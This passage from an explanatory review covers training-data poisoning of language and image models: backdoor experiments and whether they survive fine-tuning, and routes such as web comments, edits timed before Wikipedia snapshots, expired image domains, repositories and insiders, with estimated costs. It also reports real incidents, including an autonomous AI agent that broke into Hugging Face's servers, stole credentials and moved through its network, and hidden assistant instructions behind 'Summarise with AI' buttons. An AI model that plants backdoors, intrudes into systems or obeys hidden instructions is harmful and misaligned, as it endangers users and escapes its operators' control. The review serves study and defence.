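Alber and colleagues also built a method for screening the model's answers. It identifies harmful medical claims using a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between drugs, diseases, symptoms and other medical concepts. The review gives its recall as 91.9 percent, meaning it caught about 92 of every 100 harmful answers. Its precision was 81.3 percent, so about 19 of every 100 answers it flagged were harmless. Precision would be lower in a clinic where harmful answers are rarer than in the test, because a larger proportion of the flagged answers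 would be harmless. The method also doesn't change the poisoned model, so any harmful answer it misses still reaches the patient.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences for one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the tokens. Using questions that had not appeared in training, they compared the probability each model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models gave the answer favouring the attacker's brand a higher probability 52 to 55 percent of the time. At the highest poison rate, models of every size did so 71 to 74 percent of the time.

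Graf and colleagues kept poison at a fixed share of the training data as model size increased, so their larger models trained on more of it. But their figures also allow a rough comparison between models that trained on similar amounts of poison, where its share of the data differed tenfold. The token counts below are calculated from the model sizes and poison rates.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
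|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.01%: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001%: +11.2 points |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1%: +18.6 points | 709 million parameters, 0.01%: +17.6 points |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1%: +20.1 points | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01%: +18.7 points |

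In three of the four rows, the effects differ by less than 2 points despite the tenfold difference in share. Raising the amount of poison tenfold in the smallest model, from 0.001 to 0.01 percent, increased the effect from 3.0 to 9.5 points. The amount of poison thus seems to have mattered more than its share, even without a trigger. This is possibly because ordinary web pages seldom compare these brands, so there was little clean text to counteract the poison. The larger models may also have learned more from each example. Neither explanation would necessarily apply to a subject such as vaccines, about which the web contains many direct statements.

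### Does the behaviour survive later training?

A model usually goes through further training before anyone uses it, so a backdoor is of little use to an attacker if that training removes it. Souly and colleagues partly examined whether backdoors survive, using the language-switching backdoor. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because the team compared only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

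They did not put their poisoned models through the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had done so a year earlier. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used clean data for both later stages. In one stage the model learned from examples of good answers, and in the other from pairs of answers, one of which was preferable. The four attacks fared differently:

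- The gibberish backdoor survived, and in some models nearly every answer after the trigger was gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' answers were as coherent as those of clean models.
- A second backdoor made models repeat the text they had been given, which could expose private instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it revealed more than a hand-written request designed to extract the same text.
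- False beliefs and product preferences, which needed no trigger, also survived. The team judged this by which of two answers a model considered more probable.
- A backdoor meant to make models answer harmful requests did not survive in any useful form. The trigger still changed the output, but often into incoherent text, and a safety classifier found no consistent increase in harmful answers.

Later training may mainly overwrite behaviours that its examples directly contradict, which would explain the difference between gibberish and harmful answers. Safety training includes many harmful requests with safe replies, so it works directly against a backdoor that depends on such requests. It contains no examples of the trigger followed by sensible text, so it doesn't directly counter the gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possibility. Their models had trained on only about 5 percent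 of the text that the full training recipe calls for, which may have been too little to learn anything as complicated as a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, a more capable model might keep the harmful-answer backdoor.

They also looked for the smallest poison rate at which the gibberish backdoor survived. It clearly survived at 0.001 percent, which for these models was one million tokens. Their poisoned chats were short, so a million tokens probably meant thousands of documents, well above the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. Neither experiment shows that a backdoor from 250 documents would still work in a finished chatbot.

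The evidence on planted preferences is weaker than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on clean chat and safety data, then measured the brand preferences again. The table shows the results at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Share remaining |
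|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

All the models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost most of it during fine-tuning. Each score rests on 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of brands, so the last two rows may differ only by chance. The planted text in these runs looked like a labelled chat. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, so that the poison looked more like ordinary writing, it worked almost as well before fine-tuning, but afterwards the two largest models showed no measurable preference.

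A model's size alone does not predict whether a planted behaviour will last. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean later training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, and was stronger in the larger ones. Hubinger and colleagues' earlier work on "sleeper agents" also found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in large models. As Zhang and colleagues point out, however, those backdoors came from a separate fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider who plants web pages could not arrange. The type of behaviour, the way the poison expresses it and the coverage of the later training all seem to matter.

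### Can 250 documents corrupt any model?

The 250-document result quickly became a general claim about language models. The Independent quoted team members Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who put the required number at "around 250 – regardless of the size of the model or training data". Two other members, Davies and Gal (2025), also gave the result without an upper limit on model size in their short summary, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, wrote that 250 documents can poison a model with "over 13 billion parameters", though 13 billion was the largest size in the experiment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes only that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

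"Any model" goes well beyond the evidence. Trinity Large, the open model discussed earlier, trained on 17 trillion tokens, about 65 times as many as Souly and colleagues' largest model. Their 250 poisoned documents would make up 0.0000025 percent of that data. That many might still be enough, since the number needed hardly changed as the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and a rare trigger would be no more common in the clean text. But a longer training run also gives clean data more time to weaken the backdoor, which the Pythia experiment shows can happen. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern continues in larger models.

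"Corrupt" is also too broad a word. The poisoned models wrote normally unless the trigger appeared, and the gibberish they then produced was a nuisance rather than a danger to most users. Anthropic notes that researchers have found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety measures, and Souly and colleagues ask whether complex behaviours need more poison. The fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall*, which needed at least 750 examples, suggest that some do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the gibberish result makes it more plausible that attackers could poison training data, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of the most advanced models to steal data.

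The claim also depends on the 250 documents reaching the training set. Souly and colleagues put theirs there directly, but an outsider would have to publish many more to allow for those that crawlers miss or filters remove. Even so, for a simple behaviour triggered by a rare phrase, more clean text gave no measurable protection over the range they tested. This weakens the common argument that a model trained on trillions of tokens must be safe because any one person's contribution is negligible.

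## How could poisoned data get into a training set?

An outsider who wants 250 poisoned documents in a training set has to get them into a source the developer uses, and then past the developer's checks. Insiders and hired workers can skip some of these steps. The table lists the main entry points, roughly in the order data passes from its source to a finished model.

| Entry point | Who can change the data | Weak point |
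|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Anyone who runs a site or can post a comment | Filters judge whole pages, not the author of each part |
| Editable reference works | Anyone, until an editor undoes the change | A saved copy keeps edits that editors later undo |
| Image datasets distributed as lists of links | Whoever controls each web address now | A picture can change after somebody lists it |
| Public dataset repositories | Anyone with an account | Names, descriptions and popularity are easy to fake |
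| Hired annotators | The people who write or rank examples | Often only one person looks at an example |
| User feedback | Anyone who uses the product | One person can open many accounts |
| Insiders | Staff who can edit the data or the filters | They can make changes after the last check |

### Comments on web pages

An attacker can publish poison on a new website, but a crawler may never find it. A comment on an established site appears on a page that crawlers probably visit already. Graf and colleagues studied this route with a method they call HALFLIFE, which estimates the chance that text posted on a web page ends up in a training set. The method multiplies three probabilities:

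chance of inclusion = chance that a page accepts posts × chance that a post survives text extraction × chance that it then survives filtering

To estimate the first probability, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own questions and answers, averaging about 37 words, without posting anything on real sites. A standard program for extracting text from web pages kept 71.9 percent of these insertions.

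The pages then went through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8 percent of the pages. Language filters kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of the rest. Together, the filters kept

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 5.5 percent

and the chance of inclusion was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13 percent

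The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent. Using the lower figure, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try

250 / 0.0013 = roughly 190,000 pages

About 97 percent of pages drawn at random from the crawl have no comments. An attacker could skip those and post on only about 6,300 pages with comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

This estimate could be too low, partly because HALFLIFE treats every page with comments as open to the attacker. In a separate sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23 percent, accepted comments without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03 percent, and the number of random pages needed would rise to more than 800,000. The attacker would still need only about 6,300 successful posts, but suitable pages would be harder to find.

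The estimate also assumes that each comment stays up until a crawler returns. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have protections against automated posting that archived pages don't show. If moderators and spam filters removed nine out of ten comments before then, the attacker would need about 63,000 posts instead of 6,300. Nobody has measured how many comments would survive, because doing so would mean spamming real websites.

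The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which used much longer documents than the inserted comments, so 250 short comments might not be enough to plant the backdoor. The comments were also in fluent English, and a page containing a burst of random characters might fail the filters more often.

Some of the assumptions may make the estimate too high. The filters evaluate whole pages, so an attacker who chose well-written English pages would probably lose fewer comments than one who picked pages at random. The page seems to matter more than the wording of the comment. Graf and colleagues repeatedly revised their planted comments to get past the filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted ones.

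Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067 percent). But to reach 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments. The result is therefore better evidence that a few hundred comments could get through than that anyone could plant them on the scale of Wikipedia.

### Why advertisements failed

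An attacker could also pay an advertising network to put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive and found no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders. Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it, but most advertisements load later, when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts.

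Some crawlers do run those scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 pages again in a real browser. Most slots filled, but 76 percent of them held a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. Text appeared directly in the page in 5.6 percent of the slots. None of it came from advertisers; it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray pieces of code. Browsers isolate advertisements for security, which also keeps them out of training text. The study did not cover sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and publishes like other content.

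### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia is harder to poison than a neglected comment section because its editors undo most vandalism quickly. But developers usually train on a downloaded snapshot rather than the live site. Wikipedia publishes these snapshots, which are copies of all its articles, at regular intervals. If the snapshot program copies an article while a malicious edit is in place, the edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live article five minutes later.

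Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this attack frontrunning. It works only if the attacker can predict when the program will reach an article. Wikipedia's program started on a published schedule and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the team could usually predict the time to within about half an hour. They also found, from 18 months of past edits, that about 32 percent of the edits that editors later undid had stayed up for more than an hour.

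From these two measurements, the team estimated that 6.5 percent of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would reach a snapshot if the attacker tried once per article. Of 35 editions in other languages, 22 had higher estimates, up to 25.3 percent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. Readers of these editions are also more exposed because models for their languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

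The team made no edits, so these figures are projections. They expect that limits on how fast one person can edit and bans on suspicious IP addresses would prevent anyone from poisoning 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. Those obstacles matter much less to someone who needs to poison only a few hundred articles.

### Pictures that change after somebody lists them

Large image datasets often list the web addresses of images instead of including the images. LAION-5B, for example, contains five billion addresses, each with a caption for the picture. Publishing the pictures would require several hundred terabytes of storage and could infringe copyright or privacy. Each developer therefore downloads them from the listed addresses, perhaps when the list is already years old.

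When a dataset lists the web addresses of pictures, the picture at an address can change after the list is compiled. Suppose a clinic's website has a photograph of a healthy retina, and a dataset lists its address with the caption "healthy retina". The clinic closes and stops paying for its domain name, the part of the address that identifies the site. Anyone can then buy the name and put a picture of a diseased retina at the same address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the data may see different content.

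The team checked ten datasets and found images on expired domains in all of them. These images made up 0.71 percent of LAION-400M, which dates from 2021, and 6.48 percent of PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for $1,000, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired by then.

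To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests those domains received. They answered each request with an error message instead of a picture. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so the attack has to work with the existing ones. The team tested an attack under this limit on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten words, such as "apple", they replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions contained the word with copies of one unrelated picture. A model trained on the altered data gave the picture the intended wrong label for six of the ten words.

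The researchers also looked for real attacks of this kind and found none. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who had replaced the pictures with advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but more than 170 million of its images had changed at least slightly since its release, and they could inspect only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains that hosted them, so they could easily have missed a small attack.

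### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten image datasets about the problem and suggested publishing a hash for every picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes even slightly. Six of the datasets now come with hashes. The team also gave img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such lists, an option to check the hashes.

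The checks are optional because they discard many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the original files. Websites often resize or compress pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A developer who checks every hash would lose more than 60 percent of the images still available. This loss may help explain why three more datasets appeared without hashes after the team first published its findings.

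Reviewers for the conference that published the paper in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks. Both points are right. The weakness comes from how people publish and download data, and maintainers can change that without new science.

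The team recommended that Wikipedia copy articles in random order or hold each snapshot back while trusted editors undo bad changes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper records no change to the snapshots. Government agencies have also taken up the findings. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and agencies including the US National Security Agency and the FBI issued joint guidance that treats poisoned data and the data supply chain as major risks. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the agencies warn of both expired domains and edits timed before a snapshot.

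### Public dataset repositories

Developers often download datasets from repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can upload data. An attacker who uploads a dataset there controls everything in it, including captions and labels, but persuading people to use it is difficult.

Popularity is a poor guide to whether an upload is safe. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), somebody copied the description of an OpenAI model almost word for word and uploaded a fake version containing software that steals passwords and other data. The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number. The upload was a model that did its damage by running code, not poisoned training data, but the same imitation could make a poisoned dataset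 look trustworthy.

Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* describes a case much closer to poisoning, though the account is unverified. The author claims to have uploaded a fine-tuning dataset of 1,050 code samples, 50 of them designed to plant a backdoor. The dataset reportedly stayed online for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times before the author reported it and Hugging Face removed it. Outsiders can't easily check the story because the dataset is gone. The account also doesn't identify any model trained on the data, and a download doesn't mean that anyone used it for training.

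The best-documented incident involving a dataset is a break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, in July, a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system to run code on one of its servers. The intruder, an autonomous AI system, then obtained passwords and moved into other parts of the network. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports a later finding that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, which seem to contain cybersecurity exercises and their solutions, and no other customers' datasets or models.

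None of these incidents is a confirmed case of somebody altering a public dataset to corrupt the models trained on it. But the July break-in shows that attackers don't necessarily have to upload a fake. Anyone who gained permission to edit a repository's files could change a popular dataset under its real name, and developers who trusted the original would have little reason to check it again.

### Annotators, users and insiders

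For fine-tuning, developers often pay annotators to write example answers or to choose the better of two answers. These workers can add poison without having to get it past a web crawler or filter. If 40 people write 10,000 examples in equal shares, each contributes 250, or 2.5 percent of the set, which is a far larger share than an outsider could expect to get into a pretraining set. The developer can give some questions to several annotators and compare their answers. This will expose someone who often gets things wrong, but it may miss an annotator who gives bad advice about only one drug.

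A malicious annotator has less control when ranking answers than when writing them, because they can only choose between answers that a model or another person has supplied. User feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, is limited in the same way. If a developer trains on those clicks, people with many accounts can reward answers that favour a certain product, but they can't easily teach the model a phrase it never produces. Training on the conversations themselves gives users much more control, as Microsoft's experience with its chatbot Tay suggests.

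An insider has the most control over the data. An engineer might add files after the filters have run, weaken a filter so that it accepts them, or delete the record of the change. Hashes don't help if the insider alters the data before anyone computes them, because the poisoned file will then pass every later hash check. In proposing their defences, Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that the people who maintain and distribute the data are honest. However, a company knows who its staff are and can restrict and log what they do, which it can't do with anonymous commenters.

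### Access, checking and reach

Pretraining data is the easiest to reach because anyone can publish on the web, and it receives the least human attention because trillions of tokens are too many for people to read. The automatic filters look for bad writing, and Graf and colleagues note that they are not specifically designed to detect attacks. One poisoned comment that gets past the filters could end up in the training data for models from several companies, because Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other well-known open datasets. But each page makes up a tiny part of the data, and later training may weaken or remove what the model learned from it.

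Poison also spreads from large datasets into smaller ones. Carlini and colleagues found that developers rarely downloaded the billion-image lists in full and more often drew smaller collections from them. One of these, LAION-Aesthetics, consists almost entirely of images from a larger LAION list. A developer who carefully chooses a small dataset may therefore still depend on the same expired domains as the larger list. If a maintainer removes a bad picture from the large list, it stays in the smaller ones until somebody updates those too.

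When a company produces fine-tuning data in-house, fewer people have access to it, and those who do usually work under contract. The sets are also small enough for people to read a substantial part of them. But each example has more influence on the model, and there may be little or no later training to undo the damage from a poisoned one. A fine-tuning set downloaded from a public repository has the same weaknesses and may lack these protections, because a stranger may have written every example and the developer may not have read any of them.

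Small specialised datasets are the hardest for a stranger to reach. To get into the clinic's table of 2,000 patients, an attacker would have to work at the clinic, break into its computers or send it false referrals. A doctor who reads the table might notice 40 patients with high blood sugar, the same referral code and no diabetes. But a single supplier can dominate part of a small table. If the clinic has records of only 30 patients with a rare form of diabetes, and 25 of them come from practice K7, the model will learn about that disease mostly from K7's records. If those are false, only five correct records at most will be left to offset them.

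A poisoned clinic table normally affects one model and the patients who depend on it, but the damage spreads further if the clinic shares the data. Once a hospital group merges the table with those from twenty other clinics and removes the referral codes to protect privacy, its doctors can no longer see that the strange patients all came from one practice.

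## Who has tried to corrupt AI training data, and did it work?

No public evidence shows that outsiders have damaged a leading commercial AI model by poisoning its training data. Propagandists, protesters and artists have all published material that could do so, and some openly say that this is their aim. The clearest successes changed what a chatbot found on the web while it was answering, without changing the model itself. But companies rarely publish their training sets, and a backdoor can stay hidden, so an attack could have worked without anyone noticing.

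### What Tay learned

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016, saying that it would get smarter through conversation. Trolls then got it to post offensive tweets. Some of the most notorious ones required no learning, because a user could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. Even so, people often cite the tweets as the first successful poisoning of a chatbot.

Tay also posted offensive messages that nobody had dictated, which suggests that it was reusing phrases from earlier conversations. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but it never published a full technical account, so outsiders can't tell whether the trolls changed the model's parameters or only added phrases to a store. Tay shows that a system that reuses strangers' words without checking them is easy to corrupt. It is weak evidence about today's language models, because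 their parameters usually don't change while people talk to them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a language model for European languages, states that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites collect all their material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

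The American Sunlight Project, a research group, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text so that language models will absorb it. It is less certain whether the network was set up for this purpose. The group wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", according to the AI Incident Database. His remark shows that somebody had the idea, but not that the network was carrying it out.

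The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Its report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised this figure because NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, some of which were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

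For the later audit, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used it to support a falsehood. All 34 were answers to narrow questions about claims that the mainstream press had hardly covered. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited the network. The auditors found little evidence of grooming and attributed the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published little.

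These explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Citations are also a poor test of whether a claim came from training data, because a model can repeat what it learned in training without citing anything. Of the 21 false answers, 17 did not rely on a Pravda link. About two thirds of the false answers came from Google's Gemini, while Microsoft's Copilot gave almost all the Pravda citations. The audit can't establish where Gemini's errors came from.

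Demos, a British think tank, found more trouble with a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), the researchers took 50 of the group's claims and questioned five companies' models about them in English, French and German. In 16.6 percent of the answers, the models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent of the answers discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

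One OpenAI model cited the foundation as evidence that processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian army warehouses. OpenAI replied that it had retired that model, which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. The citations again suggest that the model retrieved the material when it answered, which a company can prevent by blocking the site.

### Has Russian propaganda reached the models themselves?

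The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for an effect on training by searching the web archive Common Crawl. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is far more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in experiments, but those documents all taught the same response to a rare trigger. The Pravda articles are also a tiny share of the archive, since each monthly crawl contains about 2 billion items. A tiny share might still matter on topics that few others write about. Graf and colleagues shifted small models' brand preferences with poison that made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens.

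The lab could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The team gave the model the opening of a text and checked whether it could complete the rest. The results for older propaganda varied:

- The model reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.
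- It could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of a separate Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.
- It did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites. Their text loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, so the crawler had saved empty pages.

DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised". The model completed the RT article from its opening, so it must have trained on that text, which supports the claim in a limited sense. But this doesn't show that the model would tell a user the article is true. For the Pravda network, the lab showed only that the pages had reached an archive from which developers later select and filter text. At least one developer, the TildeOpen team, has acted on the risk by removing the network's domains from its training data.

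There is better evidence that ordinary state media influence models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, July 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared CulturaX, an open dataset of web text, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles. That was 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the matches in the dataset.

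The team then trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model was asked questions in Chinese, and almost 80 percent of the time its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The evidence on commercial models is less direct. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

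Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state media to see what changes. Chinese web text might also be more favourable to the government for reasons other than state control. However, the team found a similar pattern across 37 countries, with models more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Messing, a member of the team, reports that the pattern persists in current models. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been unintentional, because states wrote the articles to persuade people. It is therefore not poisoning, but propagandists can see from it what they could achieve by deliberately targeting training data.

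### Selling products through chatbots

Companies have a motive to influence what chatbots recommend, and a new trade, generative engine optimisation, offers to help them do it. Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that marketers now write material specifically for language models and edit existing content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Some of that text will probably end up in training sets, whether or not anyone intends it to.

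Most documented cases involve text that chatbots retrieve while answering, not their training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the world's best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page while answering rather than during training, because pretraining a large model takes weeks or months. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarise with AI" buttons, telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This changes the notes an assistant keeps about a user, not the model's parameters.

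However, promotional text does get into training data. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 test passages to complete, the model filled in the phone numbers and addresses of firms whose paid press releases had appeared on Glassbridge-linked sites. These press releases were ordinary advertisements and did not need to be designed as poison to get in. The lab did not test whether they made the model more likely to recommend the firms. No public case from 2025 or 2026 shows a company successfully planting a preference for its product in a leading commercial model's training data.

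### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

Some protesters want to make models worse in general. In January 2026, an anonymous group whose members say they work in the AI industry launched Poison Fountain. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), website owners add links to pages of deliberately faulty material, which AI companies' crawlers are meant to collect. The Register, which first reported the project, says the material is computer code with subtle errors.

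The 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues inspired the campaign. *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* says the experiment showed that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. That misreads the result, because those models worked normally without the trigger. Poison Fountain's faulty code has no trigger, so its effect should depend much more on its share of all the code in the training set. A website owner who saves one faulty page and serves it to every crawler will mostly produce duplicates, which developers routinely remove.

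A commenter in the forum discussion *Poison Fountain* raised a different objection. The commenter argued that much of the recent progress in language models comes from reinforcement learning and from improvements in how models run, and that poisoned web pages affect neither. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for instance, a program can run the model's code and reward the model only if the code works. This may correct some bad habits from pretraining. The campaign has not published evidence that its material has affected any model.

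Crawler traps are more reliable at wasting a crawler's time than at harming a model. Nepenthes, a program that appeared in January 2025, generates an endless maze of pages that link only to one another. A crawler that ignores the site owner's instructions can spend a long time there collecting meaningless text assembled from word statistics. Quality filters can easily reject this text, though the owner may hope it harms a model. Generating the pages also uses the owner's server resources. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, introduced a similar trap in March 2025 but filled it with accurate scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation.

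By August 2026, these projects had become part of a wider online movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the web with misleading generated content or upload corrupted files for future models to train on. It says a commercial system is much harder to poison than a Wikipedia paragraph because companies filter their data, and it cites no model that the movement has damaged.

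### Glaze and Nightshade

Someone can imitate an illustrator's style by fine-tuning an image generator on a few dozen of their pictures. Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 to prevent this. Image generators convert each training picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content and style. Glaze makes small changes to the pixels so that these numbers resemble those of a picture in another style. A charcoal portrait still looks like charcoal to a person, but a model trained on it might learn to produce something closer to an oil painting. In the team's tests, artists judged that Glaze had disrupted the imitation in more than 92 percent of their ratings, and in more than 85 percent when the imitator tried to get around it.

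Nightshade, from the same laboratory, corrupts what a model learns about a subject. It might alter a picture of a dog so that the numbers a model computes from it resemble those for a cat. The caption still correctly says "dog", which makes this a clean-label attack. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when somebody asks for dogs. The team reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output for one subject in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model, and that the damage spread to related subjects. So few can be enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of most subjects.

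People have downloaded the two programs millions of times, but their published successes were against models that researchers trained themselves. No public evidence shows that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator.

Researchers later found ways to remove the protection. In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues showed that simple steps, such as enlarging a picture with freely available software, made imitation possible again despite Glaze and similar programs. Artists are at a disadvantage because they have to publish first, and an imitator may already have copies of their old pictures by the time they install a better version of Glaze. In 2025, another team presented LightShed, a program that recognised pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98 percent accuracy and could remove much of the alteration.

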